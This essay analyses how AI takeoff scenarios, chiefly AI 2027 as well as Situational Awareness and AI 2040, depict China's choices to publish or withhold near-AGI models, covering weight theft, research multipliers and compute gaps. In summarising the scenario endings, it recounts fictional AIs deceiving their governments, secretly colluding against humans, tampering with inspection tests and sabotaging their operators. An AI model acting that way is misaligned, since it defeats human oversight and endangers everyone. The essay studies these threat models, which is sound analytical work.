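# How AI takeoff scenarios depict China's decisions to release or withhold models near AGI

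## What a release decision is, and why it matters when AI does AI research

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use a new AI model, and in what form. The developer may publish the model for anyone to download, sell access to it over the internet, or keep it for its own researchers or its government. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many of their strongest models. Whether they keep doing so matters more as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. This is because an AGI model could take over much of the work of building its successor.

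Forecasters call the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, whether quickly or slowly, a takeoff. Several have written detailed takeoff scenarios, and most had to decide what China does with its models. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, in which China nationalises its AI research and its intelligence agencies plan to steal the leading American company's model.

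### Weights, access and secrecy

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in an ordinary but very large computer file. In *AI 2027*, the weights of the leading American model take up several terabytes. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove the refusals its developer built in.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many people avoid calling such models "open source" because the developer may still keep the training data and code private. With access through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests and receive outputs. The developer can then watch for misuse, block a customer or a whole country, and quickly change or withdraw the model. A rival can still copy some of the model's abilities without the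 weights by collecting a large number of outputs and training its own model on them, a technique known as distillation.

Under internal-only use, outsiders get neither the file nor the outputs, and may not know that the model exists. American companies already withhold some models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the companies' unreleased models are more powerful than those the public can use. A developer can also mix policies, such as by selling a small model while keeping its largest for its own staff.

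Publishing weights is the one release choice that a company can't reverse. It can later open up a closed model or cut off API customers, but once strangers have downloaded the weights, deleting the file from its own site doesn't stop their copies from working. The company can't count those copies or repair them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce against a foreign army or an anonymous user. A developer that is unsure how dangerous or valuable its model is therefore has a reason to wait, though it risks losing users if a competitor publishes first. In *AI 2027*, several competing public models, one of them open-weight, catch up with the previous model from OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. OpenBrain then releases a model it had been using internally.

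### What changes when a model can do research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing most of the work of designing, coding and testing better AI systems. The AI R&D progress multiplier is the usual measure of how much AI speeds up this work, even before AI does most of it. It is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than without it. In an example from *AI 2027*, a company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without.

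The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time that experiments take to run, so a tool that only doubles coding speed does not produce a multiplier of 2. It excludes compute, the chips and running time available for training and using AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, so a multiplier of 1.5 raises the overall pace by only a quarter. The multiplier also measures only relative speed, not how far progress can go. If the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year under human researchers, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before progress ran into diminishing returns and physical limits.

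Access to such a model can keep a rival from falling further behind. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another in algorithms and has a model that multiplies its research speed by 1.5, while the follower has no such model. After a year, the leader has made 18 months' worth of progress and the follower 12, so the gap has grown from six months to twelve. With a multiplier of 3, it would have grown to thirty. If the follower instead gets the model's weights on the first day, both advance at the same speed and the gap in know-how stays at six months, and the follower can also use the leader's best model.

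A company that acquires a chatbot can sell it or run it until something better comes along, but a research model also speeds up work on every later model its holder builds, including models that contain nothing of the original. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 speeds up its owner's research by 50%, and China could gain nearly as much by stealing the weights. Publishing the weights would give every laboratory the same gain at once. Market share is then no longer the main issue in a release, and a government has reason to take an interest.

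The rival's gain depends on its chips, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and an AI researcher supplies only labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiment compute count about equally, so doubling the speed of algorithmic discovery takes four times the labour. The same formula implies that a laboratory with as much AI labour as the leader but a quarter of its experiment compute would make discoveries at half the speed. The laboratory would also need additional chips to run its AI researchers. Someone else's research model is therefore valuable to a country short of chips, but does not close the gap on its own.

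### How far research automation had come by late 2026

The most direct evidence comes from an American company, Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, draws on internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic made available. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has summarised its findings. According to this summary, the capabilities of Anthropic's models grew about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. METR's plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

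That doubling refers to overall progress, so it implies a larger multiplier on algorithmic progress alone, which Cotra estimates at 2.5 to 3. From that, and allowing for easy discoveries running out sooner, she estimates a speed-up in researchers' labour of perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret the same assessment as an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times in overall progress, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* places five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

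Outsiders cannot check most of this, which weakens the finding as public evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This shows that a leading company treats knowledge about its research process, not just its weights, as something a rival could use.

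Tests of individual tasks give a more mixed picture. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

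Models do worse where no automatic check exists. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, though the newest models came close and those from a year earlier had clearly fallen short, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

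The investor Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the forecasts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the task lengths in the AI 2027 scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate, and finds the scenario's figures more than 100 times too high. Naam therefore places the scenario far ahead of reality, while its own creators place it five months behind. Both can be right, since they measure different things. A researcher who hands out many short jobs and discards the failures may work much faster with agents that rarely finish a long job alone. A model's value to a rival depends on how much it speeds up research, and there is less public evidence on that than on task length.

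It also doesn't follow that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that readers of METR's assessment tend to conflate. He considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then feed on itself until it reaches superintelligence, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

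### What a scenario forecast can show

A scenario forecast is a dated story of one possible future. The main argument for the method is that the story is concrete enough for readers to check later. "China may restrict its models at some point" is hard to prove wrong, but readers can check whether a named kind of event happened in the middle of 2026. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though his co-authors say it also got many things wrong. Writing out the whole sequence of events also helps authors find out which of their assumptions clash.

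The weakness of a scenario is that each step can be likely while the story as a whole probably won't happen, and vivid detail makes this easy to forget. Suppose a reader gives a 70% chance to each of four steps: Beijing merges its AI companies, the merged project stops publishing weights, Chinese spies try to steal an American model, and they succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. In practice the steps depend on one another, which raises the figure (a state that has merged its companies can more easily stop them from publishing), but the whole story can never be more likely than its least likely step.

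*AI 2027* includes similar warnings. It depicts "one of many possible futures", and its authors consider the period after 2026 much less predictable than the period before. They think events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than they wrote. In a later note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

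Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found that too few forecasts in the field have been resolved to show how well calibrated forecasters are. They advise planners to treat forecasts the way defence staffs treat a crisis over Taiwan, as a case that deserves a plan whether or not it is probable. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions about how the outlook would change if someone chose differently. A release decision is such a choice, and a scenario that reports one without giving a reason for it is of little use to a planner.

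Five questions show what a scenario assumes about China. An unanswered question is also a finding, because it means the scenario either assumes an answer without stating it or treats release as irrelevant.

1. How many Chinese projects are there? A single national project can hold to a single policy. With ten competing companies, one that wants users badly enough can put a strong model into everyone's hands.
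2. Who decides on release? A founder, a board of investors and a ministry have different things to lose.
3. What do they release? The answer may be weights, API access or nothing, and it may differ between the best model and an older or smaller one. A country can publish a great deal while it holds back its strongest system.
4. How does China gain its capability: by its own work, by copying through distillation, or by theft? The source of a model affects what its holder can do with it. A project that runs on stolen weights would expose the theft by publishing them.
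5. What event changes the policy? It might be a leap by an American model, an accident, or an order from Beijing. A scenario that names the trigger gives later readers something to look for, and lets them tell a forecast that failed from one whose condition never came about.

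## AI 2027: one nationalised Chinese project that keeps its models closed

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, answers four of these questions in detail. The leading Chinese companies merge into one project controlled by the Communist Party's leaders, who set it up because they fear losing the race to AGI. The project combines its own research with a stolen American model. The scenario leaves open what the project releases. Its main text, footnotes and appendices describe no Chinese release and give no reason for the absence.

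### How several companies become one project

AI 2027 begins with several capable Chinese developers. It names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as real companies with strong AGI projects, then invents a leader called DeepCent to avoid singling one out. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. For comparison, AI 2027 cites January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 a month after OpenAI released the similar o1. It judges that the real gap was wider, because OpenAI presumably had a model of R1's quality in-house a few months before o1 came out. Comparing public release dates understates a follower's lag whenever the leader holds models back.

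In AI 2027, China's main handicap is compute. It has about 12% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to 3 million Nvidia H100 chips and double what it had a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents added, 800,000 come from chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports. China's own chips are about three years behind the best from Taiwan, and engineers find the older technology harder to work with.

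The General Secretary, China's top leader, has preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Party now convince him that he can't ignore the AI race any longer. He starts to nationalise AI research, and over about a year the companies merge into a state-led collective. At first they only exchange ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres, so that one site might train a new model while another runs experiments. This is the only time in the story that Chinese developers share weights, and they do so only within the collective.

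The physical centre of the project is the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a new data centre with guarded offices and housing at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Almost half of China's AI compute soon works for the DeepCent-led collective. More than 80% of new chips go to the CDZ, rising above 90% by the end of the year. AI 2027 explains that these figures aren't higher because much of the existing compute runs recommendation systems for internet companies or sits in small clusters around the country, and some companies had already ordered chips for other purposes. The CDZ has enough electricity for the world's largest single cluster at least a year before it has the chips to use it.

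This shortage is the main argument for merging. Half of China's 12% share is about 6% of the world's AI compute, and five companies dividing that equally would each have little more than 1%. OpenBrain alone has 20% by the following summer. AI 2027 describes centralisation as China's only advantage, and it also lets the government concentrate its security on one site. These reasons explain why the companies would pool their chips and researchers, but not why the merged project would stop publishing, since one laboratory can publish weights as easily as five can.

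### The theft of Agent-2 and what China gains

Even after the merger, China falls further behind in algorithms, because OpenBrain's better models speed up OpenBrain's research. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, but they may have only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and improve its security. They decide to wait for a better model instead of stealing Agent-1 at once, at the risk that the better model will be out of reach.

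By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress, and decides not to release it. About 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 American officials know what the model can do. Chinese spies inside the company also know, so the secrecy hides Agent-2 from the public and America's allies but not from Beijing. In February the Chinese leadership orders the theft of Agent-2, which succeeds, though OpenBrain detects it almost immediately.

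In response, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage. China now has 40% of its AI compute in the CDZ and has disconnected the site from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. DeepCent has to make Agent-2 run well on a mixture of weaker chips, and it uses Agent-2 itself to help with the engineering. Within about a month, it runs its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies run theirs.

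China gains only once from the theft, while OpenBrain keeps improving its models. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, raises the company's multiplier to 4 in March and 10 in June, and the multiplier reaches 25 by August. By then DeepCent has trained its copy of Agent-2 further and reached a multiplier of 10, which leaves it two months behind.

China's share of the world's AI compute has slipped to 10%, against 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together. About 60% of the Chinese chips are in the CDZ. (In the authors' own summary of *AI 2027*, the CDZ alone has 10% of the world's AI compute, a share that the full text assigns to the whole country.)

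The American government then catches China's last spy, so DeepCent has to train its own models. In Beijing, doves propose a second theft, while hawks propose action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China also asks for an arms control treaty but makes no progress with American diplomats.

The Chinese project also affects American decisions. In September and October, researchers collect evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. A committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it. Those who want to continue point out that DeepCent is only two months behind and that a pause would give away the lead. The story has a separate ending for each outcome.

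### What DeepCent's AI does in the two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November DeepCent is three months behind. Chinese safety researchers have persuaded the General Secretary that advanced AI may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He offers large concessions in return for a joint pause, but the President refuses.

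By early 2028 China has DeepCent-2, which is slightly superhuman and misaligned. It works out that Agent-5, OpenBrain's newest model, is deceiving the American government, because it would do the same in that position. The two AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each then urges its government to arm against the other country. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which both are replaced by Consensus-1, an AI they will design together, and the two governments accept. Consensus-1 carries out its designers' goals, and in 2030 it wipes out humanity.

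In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and so loses its lead. By December 2027 DeepCent has caught up. The American government has meanwhile closed the AGI projects of five trailing companies and moved most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute to 50%, five times DeepCent's. China began merging its own companies more than a year earlier.

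The extra chips let OpenBrain pull ahead again. In February 2028, its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, and American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40%. DeepCent suspects that its model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned, but believes that slowing down would mean losing. The Party orders DeepCent to use a quick alignment method that seems promising to everyone in the room, but it fails.

The next model, DeepCent-2, advises the Chinese government and becomes part of its military. In July 2028 it secretly offers Safer-4, the American superintelligence, a free hand in China in exchange for resources in space. Safer-4 reports the conversation to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty that the two AIs have drafted as cover. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage its attempts. A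 bloodless coup follows, and then elections.

In both endings, China keeps its best model away from its rivals and still loses control of it. In the slowdown ending, the secrecy even helps DeepCent-2. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts in June 2028 that the model is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China gives them access to the weights. The Chinese leaders refuse, and their only reason is that they suspect an American trick. They agree instead to run a set of American-designed tests in their own data centres, and the tests find nothing wrong, perhaps because DeepCent-2 has tampered with the results. This is the only scene in which Chinese leaders decide whether to give outsiders a model's weights.

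### Which models reach the public

The authors usually explain OpenBrain's release decisions. They describe no such decision by DeepCent.

| Date in the story | Model | Decision | Reason in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | An open-weight model from an unnamed developer | Publish the weights | None |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 (OpenBrain) | Release | Rivals have caught up with Agent-0, the previous public model |
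| Late 2026 | Agent-1-mini (OpenBrain) | Release | Rivals seem to be catching up again |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 (OpenBrain) | Keep in-house | The model is dangerous, and OpenBrain wants it for research |
| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini (OpenBrain) | Release | American rivals have released stronger models and want regulation |
| 2028, race ending | Agent-5 (OpenBrain) | Release | A safety study shows that it refuses malicious requests |
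| May 2028, slowdown ending | A smaller Safer-4 (OpenBrain) | Release | None, but it has secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI |
| 2028 | DeepCent-1 and DeepCent-2 (China) | None described | None |

AI 2027 doesn't give the nationality of the open-weight model in the first row. It could be Chinese, since DeepCent's six-month lag in mid-2026 would put the company near that level, but it could as easily come from an American or European company. After this model helps push OpenBrain into releasing Agent-1, the scenario doesn't mention open weights again. The closest later reference is in the slowdown ending, where activists in autumn 2027 "talk about UBI [universal basic income] and open source". Even where AI 2027 cites DeepSeek's real models, it discusses how good they were and doesn't mention that anyone could download them. Critics have since complained about this omission.

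Other parts of the story contain possible reasons for Chinese secrecy, the most direct of which is military. By August 2027, Chinese leaders believe that small differences in AI will later become critical differences in military strength, and they have airgapped the project.

Misuse is another possible reason to keep models closed, though AI 2027 raises it only for an American model. Before OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, an outside evaluator retrains it and finds that it could help amateurs make biological weapons. The American government sees a significant chance that terrorists with the weights could destroy civilisation. As long as the model stays on OpenBrain's servers, its safeguards hold and it is of little use to terrorists. The same argument would apply to a Chinese model of that strength.

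The theft is a weaker reason for China to keep its models closed than it may seem. Publishing stolen weights would normally expose the thief, but the White House learns of this theft at once and retaliates, so China has little left to hide from Washington. The theft also would not explain why China withholds the models that DeepCent trains later.

These reasons apply mainly to the strongest models. OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself for long periods while offering the public smaller versions. DeepCent could do the same, or publish the weights of an old model that no longer matters to the race. *AI 2027* doesn't mention Chinese chatbots, foreign customers or what happens to the models Chinese companies published before the merger. It therefore forecasts fairly clearly that China's best model stays secret, but much less clearly that Chinese companies stop publishing models altogether.

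### What a two-month lag is worth

A lead of two months sounds small, but its value depends on how fast research is moving. Suppose that OpenBrain's multiplier stays at 25. In two months it then makes as much algorithmic progress as human researchers would make in

2 × 25 = 50 months,

or a little over four years. In the middle of 2026, at the multiplier of 1.5 that OpenBrain had reached early that year, DeepCent's six-month lag was worth only nine months of ordinary progress. The delay in calendar time has since shrunk by two thirds, while the gap in know-how has grown more than fivefold.

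OpenBrain's lead also grows by 15 months' worth of ordinary progress every month, because its progress multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. Publishing its best weights would erase much of that lead, so OpenBrain has an obvious reason to withhold them.

China's reason for keeping its models closed is less obvious, because it is behind. If DeepCent published its August model, OpenBrain would gain little, since it already has a better one, but the other American companies would gain a great deal. They own about half of the world's AI compute, which is five times what China has, and in July their models are only approaching the level that OpenBrain had reached in January. A published model would speed up their research at once. China would then face several strong American competitors instead of one, and would gain little in the race. AI 2027 doesn't state this argument, but it follows from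 the scenario's numbers, and it makes a Chinese release look unthinkable within the story.

The figure of 50 months is too high, however, because the multiplier is not constant. OpenBrain's is 10 in June and reaches 25 only in August. If it grows by a steady percentage in between, it averages about 16, and two months of work are worth about 33 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. This also fits AI 2027's figures for China's DeepCent, which in August is two months behind OpenBrain and has a multiplier of 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June.

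The multiplier also leaves out compute, which accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress. An average algorithmic multiplier of 16 therefore speeds up overall progress only about 8.7 times, so a two-month lag equals around 17 months of ordinary AI progress. That is about a third of the original figure, but still more than twice the mid-2026 figure of seven and a half months.

The calculation also ignores how many chips each side has, which makes the American lead look too small. It measures only the time DeepCent needs to learn what OpenBrain knows. Even with identical models, OpenBrain could run about twice as many AI researchers and experiments. AI 2027 gives DeepCent's shortage of chips as the main reason DeepCent progresses at about half OpenBrain's pace.

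A lead in know-how can also shrink without any release. A leader that has exhausted a method must wait for a new idea while its rival catches up. At a multiplier of 25, it would use up five years' worth of improvements in less than two and a half months. OpenBrain is close to such a limit in September 2027, but escapes it in the race ending because Agent-4 designs a very different successor.

The argument for secrecy depends on a high multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a two-month lead is worth three months of ordinary algorithmic progress, which a company might well give up to win users or attract researchers. China begins to nationalise its companies in mid-2026, when the multiplier is still low, and the strongest reason for secrecy appears only a year later. A Chinese company that publishes a good model in 2026 therefore does not contradict this part of the scenario.

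### What the forecast rests on

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and many times they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play a developing crisis, and received comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and technical AI work. This is more testing than most stories about the future get, but the number of exercises doesn't show how often the players in charge of China merged its companies or kept its models secret.

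In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, but he accepted that a particular detail might be unlikely. The power plant at Tianwan and the theft in February 2027 are such details. The general forecast would survive a change of site or month, but not a China with five independent laboratories.

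AI 2027 supports its forecast of the theft better than any other part of the Chinese storyline. China has a motive because it is short of compute and its weaker models slow its research. It also has an opportunity because, according to AI 2027, no American AI project is on track to be secure against a hostile state by 2027. On RAND's five-level security scale, the top two levels protect against states. OpenBrain is at level 2 early in 2026 and reaches level 3 by the middle of the year. Its security team is large and capable, but the company mostly blocks measures that would slow down research.

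AI 2027 also gives a good economic reason for centralisation, the shortage of chips. It gives less support for the political decision. The General Secretary changes his mind because hawks warn him about the race, and the scenario ties his decision to no particular American model, accident or military event. This makes the trigger hard to look for, because an observer could find Chinese officials warning about AI competition in almost any year, and the scenario doesn't specify how much warning is enough.

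### Later revisions and the authors' own grades

The AI 2027 team began revising its dates within months of publication. In July 2025, changes to its forecasting model pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company can, but faster and more cheaply. In December, the team replaced a graph of AI progress that it had generated incorrectly. It also noted that Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder had already been 2030 when the scenario came out, three years later than in the story.

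Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting group, had built its own versions of the AI 2027 forecasting models in 2025 and expected slower progress, partly because of research bottlenecks and government intervention. It reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved toward its position during 2025 and then "snapped back" in early 2026.

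In the most systematic check so far, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By late 2026, the group considered the AI-driven speed-up of research to be five months ahead of the scenario (see the previous section), so the February grade is out of date in an important respect.

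The scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors at the end of 2025. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that prediction, they found that the top companies were within about two months of one another. A gap that small would give Chinese spies several targets of nearly equal value, so they would not have to get past the security of the best-protected one. China would also give up less by releasing a model, because a weaker Chinese model would do little to help the other American companies if they already had models as good as OpenBrain's.

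The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, has not yet graded the Chinese storyline, which starts in the middle of 2026. Its review of 2025 quotes a sentence about the arms race with China but comments only on how much AI helps with coding and research. In late November 2026, its blog listed no grading of the 2026 predictions.

AI 2027's uncertain timeline makes it harder to say when the absence of a merger counts against the scenario. It was published in April 2025 and has the Chinese leadership decide to nationalise about fifteen months later. If events ran at 65% of the predicted pace, those fifteen months would become 23, and the decision would fall in early 2027. If events ran ahead of the scenario, the decision would already be overdue.

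### AI 2040 and a China that shares its research

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the group's next large scenario, gives China a very different role. Published in July 2026, it recommends a course of action for governments, called Plan A, but does not predict that they will follow it. Under Plan A, the United States and China work together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a verified agreement that bans runaway intelligence explosions and leaves time to spread the technology's power widely. Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year.

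In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who also helped write AI 2027, calls a shared system of AI regulation the linchpin of the agreement. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, each country declares its compute, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiations continue. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires the leading companies to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models.

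This is more openness than DeepCent ever shows, but it doesn't require open weights, since a company could provide the access through an API. Publishing algorithms would still remove much of the lag calculated above. If OpenBrain and DeepCent could read each other's research, neither could build up 50 months of secret progress, and they would differ mainly in their chips. In the earlier scenario, China is secretive mostly because of the race, so it would have less reason for secrecy once a treaty stopped the race.

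*AI 2040* treats Plan A as unlikely. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the individual estimates behind the scenario give the plan a chance of only 3% to 15%, with a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. He objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. The objection is fair about the politics, since the hard part is getting two governments that distrust each other to sign. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the same two governments can't even agree on an inspection of DeepCent-2.

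## Two American strategy papers: Situational Awareness and Anthropic's 2028 scenarios

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast and recommended a policy only in their next scenario. Two other American texts describe China's AI future in order to argue for a policy. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to protect the leading AI companies from Chinese spies and eventually take charge of their work. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic urges Washington to keep China short of advanced chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both have a financial interest in the subject. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis when the essay came out, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese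 developers it describes.

### Aschenbrenner's case that China can compete

Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive by about 2027, and that a country with a lead of a year or two, perhaps even months, would then have complete military dominance. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he rated the Chinese models of 2024 as no better than those of second-tier American companies. He still saw a clear way for China to compete, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

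Aschenbrenner didn't expect a shortage of chips to stop China. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. By his figures, manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips make up 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. If manufacturing cost China three times as much, chip prices would therefore rise by at most 40% and data centre costs by at most 24%. This calculation covers only cost, and he left open how many such chips China could make.

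The largest cluster described in *Situational Awareness* would cost a trillion dollars and need 100 gigawatts of electricity. The paper predicts that power and construction will limit such projects more than chips. In the decade before the paper, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity had barely grown.

Spies would supply the algorithms. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms make computing more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. After *t* years the gain is

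10^(0.5 × *t*),

so two years of American research are worth as much to a thief as a cluster 10 times larger, and four years as much as one 100 times larger. The leading companies had stopped publishing such results, but thousands of employees knew them and almost nobody had checked those employees' backgrounds. Aschenbrenner warned that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

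Situational Awareness rejects the objection that stolen training methods are useless without the experience to apply them. It argues that Chinese engineers already know how to carry out large training runs, and that someone could explain the missing ideas in an hour-long call.

### Stolen weights, open models and state control

Aschenbrenner thinks the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 would not have helped China much. He worries most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research. Even from far behind, China could immediately use it to develop better models, and might overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. China's army and police would then use the resulting superintelligence. He doesn't suggest that China would publish a stolen model or sell access to it.

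In AI 2027, DeepCent uses Agent-2 in much the same way, but a shortage of chips keeps China behind. Aschenbrenner thinks China might have the larger clusters, so in his scenario a single theft could decide the race.

*Situational Awareness* discusses open models mainly as something that Americans publish and China copies. Its example is Yi-34B, a Chinese model that it says had essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. In a footnote to *The Project*, it argues against publishing everything because the Chinese government would get American superintelligence for free and could then build more data centres to run it, and because rogue states and terrorists would get it too.

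Situational Awareness also argues that people overrate open models. It predicts only two or three leading projects, because clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the best algorithms will be secret. Models "that lag a couple years behind" would still be released with open weights and spread the technology's benefits. The paper doesn't say which country would release them.

*Situational Awareness* forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will run an AGI project from a secure site with a few hundred researchers. The government wouldn't have to nationalise the American AI companies. They might become contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are for the military, and "voluntarily" merge under pressure.

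Aschenbrenner is much less specific about China. He expects an all-out effort once the Communist Party "wakes up" to AGI, prompted by soaring AI revenue, trillion-dollar clusters and early automation of software engineering. He doesn't say whether one project or several would run it, or who would decide on releases. This trigger is even vaguer than the one in AI 2027, where the General Secretary makes a decision in a particular year. Aschenbrenner also allows that Beijing might see AI as a threat to the Party and stifle it with regulation, though he wouldn't count on it.

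### The 2024 forecast in hindsight

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, finds his forecasts for specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected governments to tighten security as AI improved, but the US government has since loosened some export controls.

The view of Chinese construction in *Situational Awareness* has held up well on electricity. *Power Surge* (2025), a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that in 2024 alone China added more hydro, nuclear, solar and wind generation than Germany consumes in a year. A 2025 Fortune article describes power for data centres as a settled matter in China and a growing constraint in the United States.

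China's electricity has not given it the largest clusters, however. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Chips have limited China more than power has, as in AI 2027. Aschenbrenner could still be right later. The Carnegie Endowment also finds that getting power quickly matters more to a data centre's returns than energy prices or taxes, so China would have an advantage if it had enough chips.

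Aschenbrenner's forecast for open models was less accurate. He expected the gap between them and the best closed models to grow dramatically within a couple of years. Andrew Dickson, in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes him for treating open models as a side note. Chinese developers have since become important publishers of model weights, which he didn't foresee. In May 2026 Anthropic put the best American systems "at least several months", rather than years, ahead of the top Chinese ones.

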